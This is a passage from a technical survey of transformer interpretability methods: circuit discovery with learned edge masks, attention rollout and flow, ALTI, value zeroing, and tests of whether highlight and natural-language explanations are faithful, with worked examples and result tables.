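Circuit discovery is also a search for a small set of components that is enough for some behaviour. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, made the connection directly. At Princeton, they froze a model's weights and put hard concrete gates on its edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. Component $i$ then receives

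$$\sum_j \left( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right)$$

where $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component $j$ on the current sentence and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on a corrupted version, for instance one with different names. This choice of replacement affects what the result means:

| Method | Gates on | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Head pruning (2019) | attention heads | zero |
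| DiffMask (2020) | words or hidden states | learned constant |
| Sparse interventions (2021) | LSTM units | learned value that changes the prediction |
| Edge Pruning (2024) | edges | output on a corrupted sentence |

Setting a head to zero also removes anything it adds equally to every sentence. A head could therefore seem necessary only because later layers depend on that constant. Replacing the head's output with a learned constant can correct for this, so the parts that remain are more likely to carry information about the particular input. When the replacement values come from a corrupted sentence, a closed edge still carries whatever the two sentences have in common. In the task about Mary and John, both versions require a name, so the components that predict that a name comes next need not be in the circuit. The circuit explains the choice between *Mary* and *John*, but much of the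 rest of the sentence's processing happens outside it.

On a version of that task with varied wording, Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits found with 200 examples that kept 3.4% of the edges in GPT-2 Small. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, and its circuit's divergence from the full model's output was 0.25. ACDC took over five hours, with a divergence of 0.92, and edge attribution patching took 21 seconds, with a divergence of 3.47. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits in two small transformers that the researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance.

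They then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges, on logical expressions such as *(not False) and True*. When the prompt contained only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.25% right, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges got 87.25% right, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, so the model probably solves the task similarly in both cases. Finding the circuits took 32 Nvidia H100 processors, and the researchers interpreted only a small region of the result. They also warn that a circuit can reproduce the output perfectly and still misrepresent how the full model computes it.

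### Masks since 2025

Learned masks are now a standard way of finding circuits, and the benchmark *MIB* (2025) tests them alongside other methods.

 

The newer methods differ mainly in which components they gate and how they push each gate to be fully open or closed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses a plain step function in place of the hard concrete gate and penalises the number of open nodes. At every level of accuracy, it found much smaller circuits than a method that ranks nodes by attribution. *S^3martCirc* (2026) discourages half-open gates with a penalty proportional to $v(1-v)$, where $v$ is the gate value. The penalty is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) gates everything from whole blocks to single neurons, and replaces what it removes with patched activations.

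A small circuit that can do a task alone may not be the model's only mechanism for that task. DiscoGP, which learns masks over individual weights as well as edges, therefore also trains the masks so that the rest of the model does the task poorly. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to speech. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also runs the model on the edges outside a circuit, and measures how many edges two circuits share. It sets the edges it removes to zero, so its circuits must also supply the information that activations from a corrupted sentence would have provided.

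A single penalty on open gates also fails to separate useless heads from harmful ones, since it closes both. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) separates them by fitting the gates twice, once with a slight pressure to close and once with a slight pressure to open. Heads that stay open in both fits help with the task, those that stay closed in both interfere with it, and those that follow the pressure make no difference. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same two sets of gates to look for the heads behind overconfident errors.

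## Measuring how tokens mix across layers

DiffMask shows which words a transformer needs for a prediction, but it requires training extra classifiers. Attention weights are easier to obtain because the model already computes them, and by 2020 researchers often used them as explanations. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) explained why this becomes misleading above the first layer. At the bottom of the network, the vector at *cabinet* represents the word *cabinet*. Once a head has copied information from *keys* into it, the vector mixes information from both words. A head in layer 5 that puts a large weight on the position of *cabinet* may therefore be retrieving the information that *keys* is plural.

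Abnar and Zuidema, working in Amsterdam, trained a transformer with six layers and eight attention heads per layer to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, using Linzen and colleagues' agreement sentences. Its input was each sentence up to the verb, plus a classification token whose final vector determined the prediction. The model was right 96% of the time. The classification token's attention varied from word to word in the first layers but was almost uniform above the third.

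### Rollout and flow

Both of their methods trace the weights back down to the input words. They start by averaging the heads in each layer and adding the residual path, which carries each position's old vector forward unchanged. If $W$ is the matrix of attention weights and $I$ the identity matrix, the corrected weights are

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Take two tokens and two layers, and suppose that the first token can attend only to itself. The second token's attention to the first token and to itself is (0.6, 0.4) in layer 1 and (0.2, 0.8) in layer 2. The corrected matrices are

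$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the weights along every path from an input token to the final vector and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the matrices, $A_2 A_1$. The first token reaches the second token's final vector by two paths:

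$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37$$

The second token's share of its own final vector is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Raw attention in layer 2 would give the first token only 0.2, because it doesn't include what the second position had already taken from the first token in layer 1.

Attention flow treats each weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe, and computes the largest amount that could flow between an input token and the final vector. A path can carry no more than its narrowest connection allows. The first token's two paths can carry 0.1 and 0.3, so its maximum flow is 0.4, and the second token's is 0.7. The two values add up to more than 1 because the method computes each one separately. Paths that share a connection must share its capacity, so finding the maximum takes a special algorithm. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square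 for rollout.

To test the scores, Abnar and Zuidema replaced one word at a time with a token for unknown words and measured how far the probability of the right answer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these blank-out scores and each attention score, on 2,000 sentences:

| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
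| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the top layer, the correlations with input gradients were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema considered flow more reliable than rollout. However, raw attention in the first layer matched the blank-out scores almost as well as rollout did in the top layer, so part of rollout's advantage is that the researcher doesn't have to know which layer to trust. Rollout and flow helped much less on a sentiment model, a smaller version of BERT, where the top-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

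Neither score shows which answer a word favours. In one sentence that the model got right, with *article* as the subject and *systems* as an attractor, both methods gave high weights to both nouns. Changing *article* to *articles* reversed the model's answer, so the subject mattered, but the weights alone do not distinguish it from the attractor.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that Abnar and Zuidema had compared their methods only with raw attention and had not tested them on data where the important words were known independently of the network. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their own experiments because it was too slow, but *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) uses it to trace how a translation model's decoder draws on the words of the source sentence.

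Abnar and Zuidema warned that the methods rest on many simplifications. Averaging the heads weights them equally, although Voita and colleagues could remove most of a translation model's encoder heads with little loss in performance. The methods also assume, without measuring it, that the residual path contributes half. In models that read only from left to right, both methods are also biased towards the earliest words. In the example, this happens because the first token keeps flowing into the second and nothing can dilute it. Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for this bias before applying the methods to such models.

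### The vectors behind the weights

Rollout also ignores what the weights multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output at position $i$ as a sum over the input vectors $x_j$, and took the length of each term as the contribution:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad \text{contribution of } j = \lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert$$

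Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector the head would copy from position $j$ if the weight were 1. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8, twice as much as a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.5.

This resolved a puzzle about BERT. Earlier researchers had found that many of its heads put very large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues, who were mostly at Tohoku University in Japan, ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. For separators, the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the heads with the largest weights tended to multiply them by the shortest vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. A head's weights must add up to one, so when no other token is relevant, most of the weight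 seems to go to the separator.

Common words also had shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. BERT therefore limits the influence of words like *the* mainly by giving them shorter vectors, and a map of attention weights can't show this.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested attention weights and vector lengths on a translation model. With each measure, they paired every English word with the German word that had the highest score, then compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for attention weights and 25.0% for vector lengths. Two standard word-alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. For the model, these results come from pairing the German words with the English word that the decoder had just read. When the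 researchers used the word it was about to produce instead, the best error rates were 47.7% for attention weights and 41.4% for vector lengths.

### ALTI

In 2021, Kobayashi's group extended the calculation to the whole attention block, including the residual path and the normalisation that follows it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà in Barcelona kept this decomposition in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), but argued that vector length was the wrong measure because a long vector may point away from the sum it belongs to. Transformers also have a few dimensions with unusually large values, which dominate Euclidean length because it squares every number.

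Let $y$ be the attention block's output at one position and $z_j$ the part of it that comes from token $j$. Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), scores each part by how much shorter the output becomes without it:

$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_k \rVert_1)}$$

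The subscript 1 means that a vector's length is the sum of its entries' absolute values, not its Euclidean length. For example, if $y$ is (4, −2), the sum of (3, −1) and (1, −1), its length is 6. Removing the first part leaves (1, −1), which has length 2, so the first part scores 6 − 2 = 4. Removing the second part leaves (3, −1), which has length 4, so the second part scores 6 − 4 = 2. The shares are two thirds and one third.

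ALTI differs more clearly from a measure of vector length when the vectors partly cancel. For example, (5, −3) and (−1, 1) also add up to (4, −2). The Tohoku method would assign the second vector some contribution because its length isn't zero, but ALTI assigns it zero because removing it makes the output longer. This is reasonable for measuring what the output consists of, although a token that cancels part of another's contribution still affects the result.

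The position's own residual vector is part of its $z$, so ALTI measures the residual path's share instead of fixing it at half. It then multiplies the layers' score matrices together, as rollout does. Later work used the same proximity score to build graphs of how information moves through a model.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the scores by deleting words. They removed the 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words with the highest scores and averaged the drop in the probability of the model's prediction, which should be large if the scores are accurate. Then they kept only those words, which should make the drop small. The table shows the results for BERT on agreement sentences and film reviews. GlobEnc, published at about the same time, combines the Tohoku group's lengths with rollout.

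| Method | Agreement: removed | Agreement: kept | Reviews: removed | Reviews: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.108 | 0.292 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| GlobEnc | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.207 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.315 | 0.171 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.372 | 0.088 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

Most of the improvement over vector lengths came from taking direction into account. When Ferrando and colleagues used Euclidean distances in ALTI, the first agreement score barely changed, at 0.374. When they used vector lengths instead of distances, it was 0.273.

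They also compared ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights and gave nearly the same predictions. The words ALTI picked out as important varied less across the ten models than those picked out by gradient methods. Consistency is desirable but doesn't make a method right, since a method that always chose the first quarter of the sentence would be perfectly consistent. ALTI also leaves out the classifier above the model's last vector, so it gives a review the same scores whether the question is why the model predicted "negative" or why it didn't predict "positive".

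### Value zeroing

None of these methods accounts for the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the parameters in each layer. These blocks can't bring in information from other words, but they can amplify or erase what attention has just brought in. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), by Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues in Tilburg and Amsterdam, therefore measures mixing at the end of the whole layer.

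Their method, value zeroing, is a small intervention. At each layer, a head computes three vectors for every token. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, and values are what the head copies. To find out how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, the researchers set the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head of one layer, let the layer finish its computation, and compare the new output at $i$ with the original:

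$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i,\; \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the layer's normal output at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is its output without the value of $j$. If the two vectors point in the same direction, the score is zero. Deleting the whole input vector of $j$ would also change its key, so the heads would redistribute their attention over the other words. The score would then reflect both the loss of $j$ and the changed attention pattern.

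The experiments used 4,276 sentences from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical minimal pairs, with half for fine-tuning and half for testing. In each sentence, one word, the cue, determines the right answer. For example, when the verb *do* is masked in *The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne*, the cue for choosing *do* over *does* is *pictures*. BERT chose the right form 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards, so it presumably used the cues.

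Raw attention gave the cue words less weight than random scores did. Value zeroing gave them more weight than the other context-mixing scores did at every layer, and the same held for two related models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. In one sentence about *the pictures of some hat*, value zeroing highlighted *pictures*, while gradient methods tended to highlight *hat*, the attractor. When the researchers blanked out *pictures*, BERT's confidence in the correct verb fell to zero.

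The researchers also ran two tests without assuming that the model uses the cue. In the first, they used Voita and Titov's online coding method to measure how easily a probe could decode singular or plural from the masked position at each layer. If a score correctly identifies the layers that draw on the cue, decoding should be easier at those layers. In the second, they used rollout to combine the scores across layers and compared the results with blank-out scores. The table shows rank correlations for BERT before fine-tuning.

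| Score | With probe results, by layer | With blank-out, layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Vector lengths | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The first column uses only 12 layers, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.52 is weak evidence. It also puts ALTI at a disadvantage, because Ferrando and colleagues designed the method for use across all layers. Multiplying the gradient by the input had a correlation of −0.96 because it assigned importance to the cue mostly in the lowest layers, while the probe's results improved with depth.

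The second column casts more doubt on the earlier work. Attention rollout, in the first row, had a correlation of 0.71 with blank-out scores in the small Amsterdam model but −0.10 in BERT. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and sentences differ, but rollout's early success did not carry over to BERT. Even value zeroing reached only 0.26, or 0.31 after fine-tuning.

Rollout itself may be part of the reason, because multiplying the layers' scores assumes that each layer passes on a mixture in fixed proportions. Under that assumption, if a vector is one third *keys* and two thirds *cabinet*, a later layer must take the two in that ratio. But a head can read only a direction that carries grammatical number, so it may take almost everything that came from *keys*. Value zeroing includes the feed-forward block within each layer, but it relies on the same multiplication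 between layers.

Zeroing one position also leaves copies of its information elsewhere. By the middle of the network, other positions may already encode that *keys* is plural, so zeroing the value at *keys* would not remove that information. The score correctly describes what the layer takes from that position, but it doesn't measure how much the layer depends on the word.

The Tilburg and Amsterdam team also disputed the Tohoku group's 2021 finding that BERT mostly preserves each token's vector and mixes in little from the others. The Tohoku group counted everything on the residual path as the token's own, but in layer 8 the residual vector already contains information the position has absorbed from other tokens in the seven layers below.

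### Silent plurals in French

*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) applied value zeroing and vector lengths to speech recognition. The test used French homophones such as *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books"). To spell the word correctly in *Elle a perdu les livres*, a model has to use the article *les*, which sounds different from the singular *le*. The researchers collected 1,000 recordings in which an article or pronoun determines the spelling of a later noun or verb, and in which all the models transcribed both words correctly.

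A speech model divides the sound into short frames, about 19 per word in these recordings, so the researchers aligned the frames with the transcript and zeroed all the frames of one word together. They compared two models based on wav2vec 2.0 with three sizes of OpenAI's Whisper. The wav2vec 2.0 models have only an encoder, which turns the sound into letters directly. Whisper also has a decoder, which writes the transcript word by word and can use what it has already written.

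In the encoder-only models, the frames of the ambiguous word drew on the article most strongly in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15 of XLSR-53. Whisper's encoder hardly mixed the article into those frames, apart from a slight increase in some of the last layers. Its decoder took the word's grammatical number from the article in the transcript it generated.

The researchers confirmed the difference by altering the input. Silencing the article in the recording greatly reduced the encoder-only models' confidence in the right spelling but barely affected Whisper's. Whisper's confidence dropped sharply when they left the recording intact and blanked out the written article. A probe would have revealed less about the decoder, because it could recover grammatical number almost perfectly even from decoders with random weights, probably by identifying the written word.

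This is the most convincing test of value zeroing, since the spoken word contains no information about its number. In written English, a model may be able to get the verb right in several ways. An LSTM that defaults to the singular, like the one Jumelet and colleagues studied, can produce *is* while using little information from the subject. A score that rated the subject as unimportant would then be faithful, but a test based on cue words would mark it as wrong.

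### Tests on natural text

The same difficulty affects the largest recent comparison. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, took 29,000 natural sentences from the data that Linzen and colleagues collected and used a parser to mark the subject of each verb. The methods they tested had to explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. One was ALTI-Logit, a 2023 extension of ALTI that divides up the logit of a particular word, so its scores, unlike ALTI's, can differ between answers.

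The main competing method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the logit back through the network and gives each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. ALTI-Logit and LRP both treat the attention weights as constants. A newer variant, AttnLRP, also gives shares to the queries and keys that produced those weights. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the subject, which is 1 if a method always ranks it first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second.

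| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama. Arras and colleagues, some of whom had helped to develop LRP and AttnLRP, could not explain the reversal. One difference is that on Llama, ALTI-Logit gave much of the credit to the special token that begins every text. It is also the only one of these methods that records what each feed-forward block adds to the logit at the last position without tracing that contribution back to the words behind it.

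The comparison also corrected an error in the paper that introduced ALTI-Logit. The paper had reported a score of about 0.60 on GPT-2 Small because its test treated the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to another clause. With the correct subjects, the score was 0.81, so the labeling error made as much difference as the choice of method.

Tests that delete words avoid such labels but have other problems. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can score better simply because more of the input survives the deletion, and proposes holding that amount constant. This affects Ferrando and colleagues' original test less, because every method had to delete the same percentage of words. But their test still gave the model sentences with half the words missing, which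 are unlike its training data.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues that ALTI and similar methods can't separate the influence of a token from the influence of its position. For example, a high score for the first token of a text may have little to do with which token it is.

Researchers have adapted the scores to other architectures. The review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) describes ALTI+, which measures how much the source sentence and the words already translated each contribute to a translation decoder's output. *LaTIM* (2025) derives comparable scores, including a version of ALTI, for Mamba models, which have no attention weights.

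When a model reasons in a long written answer, it draws on its own earlier words as well as the prompt, which adds another kind of mixing. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links these dependencies in a graph instead of attributing each generated word separately. On two question-answering datasets, the graph improved the five underlying attribution methods in all 40 deletion tests with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by an average of 11%. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16%.

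## Testing whether explanations are faithful in Copenhagen

Attribution scores help researchers study a model, but they can also explain a single prediction to someone who has to act on it, such as a fact-checker. Since 2020, Pepa Atanasova, Isabelle Augenstein and their colleagues at the University of Copenhagen have studied how to tell whether such explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect the computation that produced the prediction.

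*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from this group, uses one fact-checking example to compare three forms of explanation. A model has to check the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, given evidence that places them in Los Angeles County, California. A highlight explanation marks the words that mattered most, perhaps *Rodney*, *California* and *USA*. A written explanation might be that the riots took place in Los Angeles County, which is the most populous county in the USA. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its steps before giving a verdict. It might establish where the riots took place, then which county is the most populous, then whether the two match.

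Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation understandable and convincing) and from utility (whether it helps them do something, such as catch a wrong verdict). Suppose the model has only learned that claims tend to be true when they share a name with the evidence. The written explanation would still be correct about Los Angeles County and would convince most readers, but it would be unfaithful because the model never used the county's population. An explanation that highlighted only *Rodney* would be more faithful but less convincing.

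An explanation's usefulness also depends on what other information the reader has. In a 2026 study by Greta Warren, Sun and colleagues, participants accepted or rejected a model's verdicts and could open two passages of evidence for each claim. Sun reports that 64% of them opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Explanations of the verdict and explanations of the model's uncertainty did not differ significantly in usefulness, perhaps because participants could make up for a poor explanation by reading the evidence.

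### Ranking the highlights

Different explanation techniques often highlight different words in the same sentence. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared six of them. Three use gradients: saliency is the plain gradient, input × gradient multiplies it by the input, and guided backpropagation lets only non-negative gradients through. Occlusion blanks out one word at a time, and Shapley value sampling estimates each word's Shapley value from random combinations of words. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one example.

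The researchers trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on three datasets in which people had marked the words that justify the right answer. One was e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The others were film reviews and tweets, which the models classified by sentiment. The researchers then computed five properties:

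| Property | How they computed it |
|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Rank the words by score and measure how high the words that people marked come |
| Confidence | Predict the model's confidence from the gap between the scores for the chosen class and for the others |
| Faithfulness | Mask 0, 10, 20, ... 100% of the words, highest scores first, and measure how performance falls |
| Consistency across models | For pairs of models with the same architecture, correlate the difference in their activations with the difference in their explanations |
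| Consistency across a dataset | Do the same for pairs of examples in one model |

Only masking directly tests whether the model depends on the highlighted words. Agreement with people measures how plausible an explanation seems. The two consistency measures use the network's internal states, on the principle that similar computations should get similar explanations. However, Atanasova and colleagues averaged the activations across layers and units before comparing models, and two networks can have similar averages while computing the answer differently.

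They ranked the techniques by rescaling each property to run from 0 to 1 and averaging the results. The table gives the results for BERT. "Length" and "mean" are two ways of reducing the gradient's hundreds of entries for each word to one score.

| Technique | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, length | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Saliency, length | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
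| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Input × gradient, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, a gradient technique came first overall in seven and LIME in two. Gradient techniques were the best on faithfulness alone, while LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling gave the best indication of the model's confidence. The choice between summarizing a word's gradient by its length or by its mean mattered more than the choice of gradient technique. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out differences. For example, the gradient (3, −3) has a mean of zero but a length of 4.2.

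On film reviews, random scores ranked above Shapley sampling and occlusion on the combined score, so that score isn't an absolute measure of quality. Atanasova and colleagues attribute the generally weak results on reviews to the length of the reviews, which averaged 835 tokens. They also found that high faithfulness and high agreement with people did not always occur together, which is a good reason not to combine the two in one ranking.

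### Written explanations that leave out the reason

A written explanation can contain words that aren't in the input, so there is often nothing to mask. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) presents two tests that avoid this problem.

The counterfactual test inserts words into the input until the model's prediction changes. The model then writes an explanation for its new prediction. If the explanation includes none of the inserted words, it counts as unfaithful. In one example, the premise described a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis was *A tall person in a suit*. The model answered "neutral". When the researchers changed the hypothesis to *A tall person in a blue suit*, the model answered "contradiction". Its explanation was that a man is not a tall person, which didn't mention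 *blue*.

To find such words, the researchers trained a second model, the editor, to insert text that leads to a chosen prediction. They used it to try four candidates at each of four positions in each input. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs in the same way.

The input reconstruction test builds a new input from the reasons given in the explanation. If those reasons were sufficient for the original prediction, the new input should produce the same prediction. Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so X can become the new premise and Y the new hypothesis. On ComVE, where the model picks the sentence that contradicts common sense, the explanation replaces the sensible sentence.

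The tests covered four types of system. Each used either one jointly trained model or two separate models to produce the prediction and the explanation, and wrote the explanation either with or without access to the predicted answer. All the models were versions of T5-base, a small transformer from Google. The table gives the range across the four systems, in per cent. CoS-E consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and the researchers found no way to reconstruct its inputs.

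| Dataset | Prediction changed | Inserted words missing, among those changed | Unfaithful by insertion | Unfaithful by reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67 | 49–58 | 31–37 | 8–10 |
| CoS-E | 57–67 | 82–88 | 49–59 | – |
| ComVE | 58–63 | 74–84 | 43–52 | 23–40 |

The last two columns are percentages of all test examples. On e-SNLI, the researchers could reconstruct only 39 to 45% of the inputs. Of the explanations they could test, 17 to 24% failed. (The paper's text gives a failure rate of up to 14% of all e-SNLI examples, but the highest rate in its detailed results is 9.7%.) None of the four systems was consistently more faithful than the others.

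An example counts toward these percentages if even one of the attempted insertions reveals a failure, so they don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful on ordinary inputs. A longer search would probably find more failures. The inserted word may also have changed the prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence, in which case an explanation that omits the word could still be faithful. Atanasova and colleagues considered this rare but didn't test it. They did check 800 examples by hand for paraphrases of the inserted words that the automatic search had missed, and found none.

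Siegel and colleagues (2024) later refined the insertion test by measuring shifts in the probabilities of the answers, so that an insertion can count even when the top answer stays the same. Researchers have also used the original version to evaluate systems that aim to write more faithful explanations, such as G-TEx, which Sun co-developed and which uses highlights to guide the text.

### Self-consistency

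One failure on ComVE shows how hard these results can be to interpret. Given the sentences *Giraffes have long necks* and *Monkeys have long necks*, the model correctly picked the second as nonsense and explained that monkeys have short necks. When this explanation replaced the sentence about giraffes, the model picked the explanation as nonsense. The two answers contradict each other, but the explanation may still reflect how the model reached the first answer.

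Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), at Heidelberg University, argued in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that existing faithfulness tests measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, because they change its input and compare its outputs. A model could give consistent answers and explanations while computing them in unrelated ways, possibly with different parameters. It could also use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself.

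Nobody knows the true reasoning behind a prediction, so they could not show directly that the tests were wrong. Instead, they ran eight tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI explanations that counted as faithful under six of the tests. Four of these six tests alter chain-of-thought reasoning and come from a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues.

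| Test | An explanation passes if | Llama 2-7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | it contains the inserted words that changed the answer | 65 | 58 |
| Biasing features | it acknowledges a suggested answer that swayed the model | 1 | 100 |
| Early answering | cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 53 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 57 | 0 |
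| Adding mistakes | an error in the reasoning changes the answer | 58 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | rewording the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged | 47 | 100 |

GPT-2's answers hardly change when its reasoning is edited, so it fails every test in which the answer should change and passes every test in which it should stay the same. Its scores show how it responds to edits, but they are very weak evidence of whether its explanations are faithful. The disagreement on Llama is weaker evidence for the objection, because different tests may measure different kinds of unfaithfulness.

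Parcalabescu and Frank also proposed a measure that doesn't edit the input, CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input token contributed to the answer, and does the same for each token of the explanation. It then averages the contributions over the explanation and compares the two sets:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \cos\big(c^{\text{answer}},\; c^{\text{explanation}}\big)$$

If three input words contribute (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to the answer and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) to the explanation, the CC-SHAP score is 0.46. If the contributions match, it is 1. On e-SNLI explanations written after the answer, Llama 2-7B scored −0.11 and its chat version scored 0.13. The Copenhagen insertion test agreed with CC-SHAP more often than any other existing test. But Parcalabescu and Frank don't claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness. The same words can matter for an answer and its explanation even if the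 model processes them differently.

The objection applies more strongly to passed tests than to failed ones. Parcalabescu and Frank describe self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so failing a test is a sign that something is wrong, even though passing one proves little. Atanasova and colleagues reported failures and warned that a model with a perfect score could still write unfaithful explanations. The objection therefore weakens their results less than it would weaken a claim that some model's explanations are faithful.

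Other researchers have responded by looking inside the model. Sun reports that Yeo and colleagues (2025) and Bhan and colleagues (2026) change hidden states or concepts and compare the effects on the answer and on the explanation. Tutek and colleagues (2025) make a model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning, then check whether its answer changes. These methods address the complaint that faithfulness tests never examine the model's computation, but they require assumptions. For example, a researcher comparing hidden states must first decide which ones matter. Sun considers it still unclear whether any current test measures faithfulness, self-consistency or something narrower.

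### Words, pairs and phrases

Highlights are easier to test, because researchers can remove the highlighted words or keep only them. But highlighting single words can't show that a model matched *the most populous county in the USA* in the claim with *Los Angeles County* in the evidence. Some techniques therefore score pairs of words or pairs of phrases, with one from each part of the input. These pairs are hard to compare with single words because the highest-scoring phrase pair may contain seven words, and removing seven words changes more predictions than removing one.

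Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, solved this by giving every technique the same number of words. If the best $k$ phrase pairs contain seven different words, the single-word technique also gets its top seven, and the word-pair technique gets as many pairs as it needs to reach seven. Let $T_k$ be the words that an explanation selects from input $x$, and $f(x)$ the model's prediction. For each example, the framework measures how often removing the words changes the prediction, and how often keeping only those words preserves it:

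$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \text{share of } k \text{ with } f(x \setminus T_k) \neq f(x), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \text{share of } k \text{ with } f(T_k) = f(x)$$

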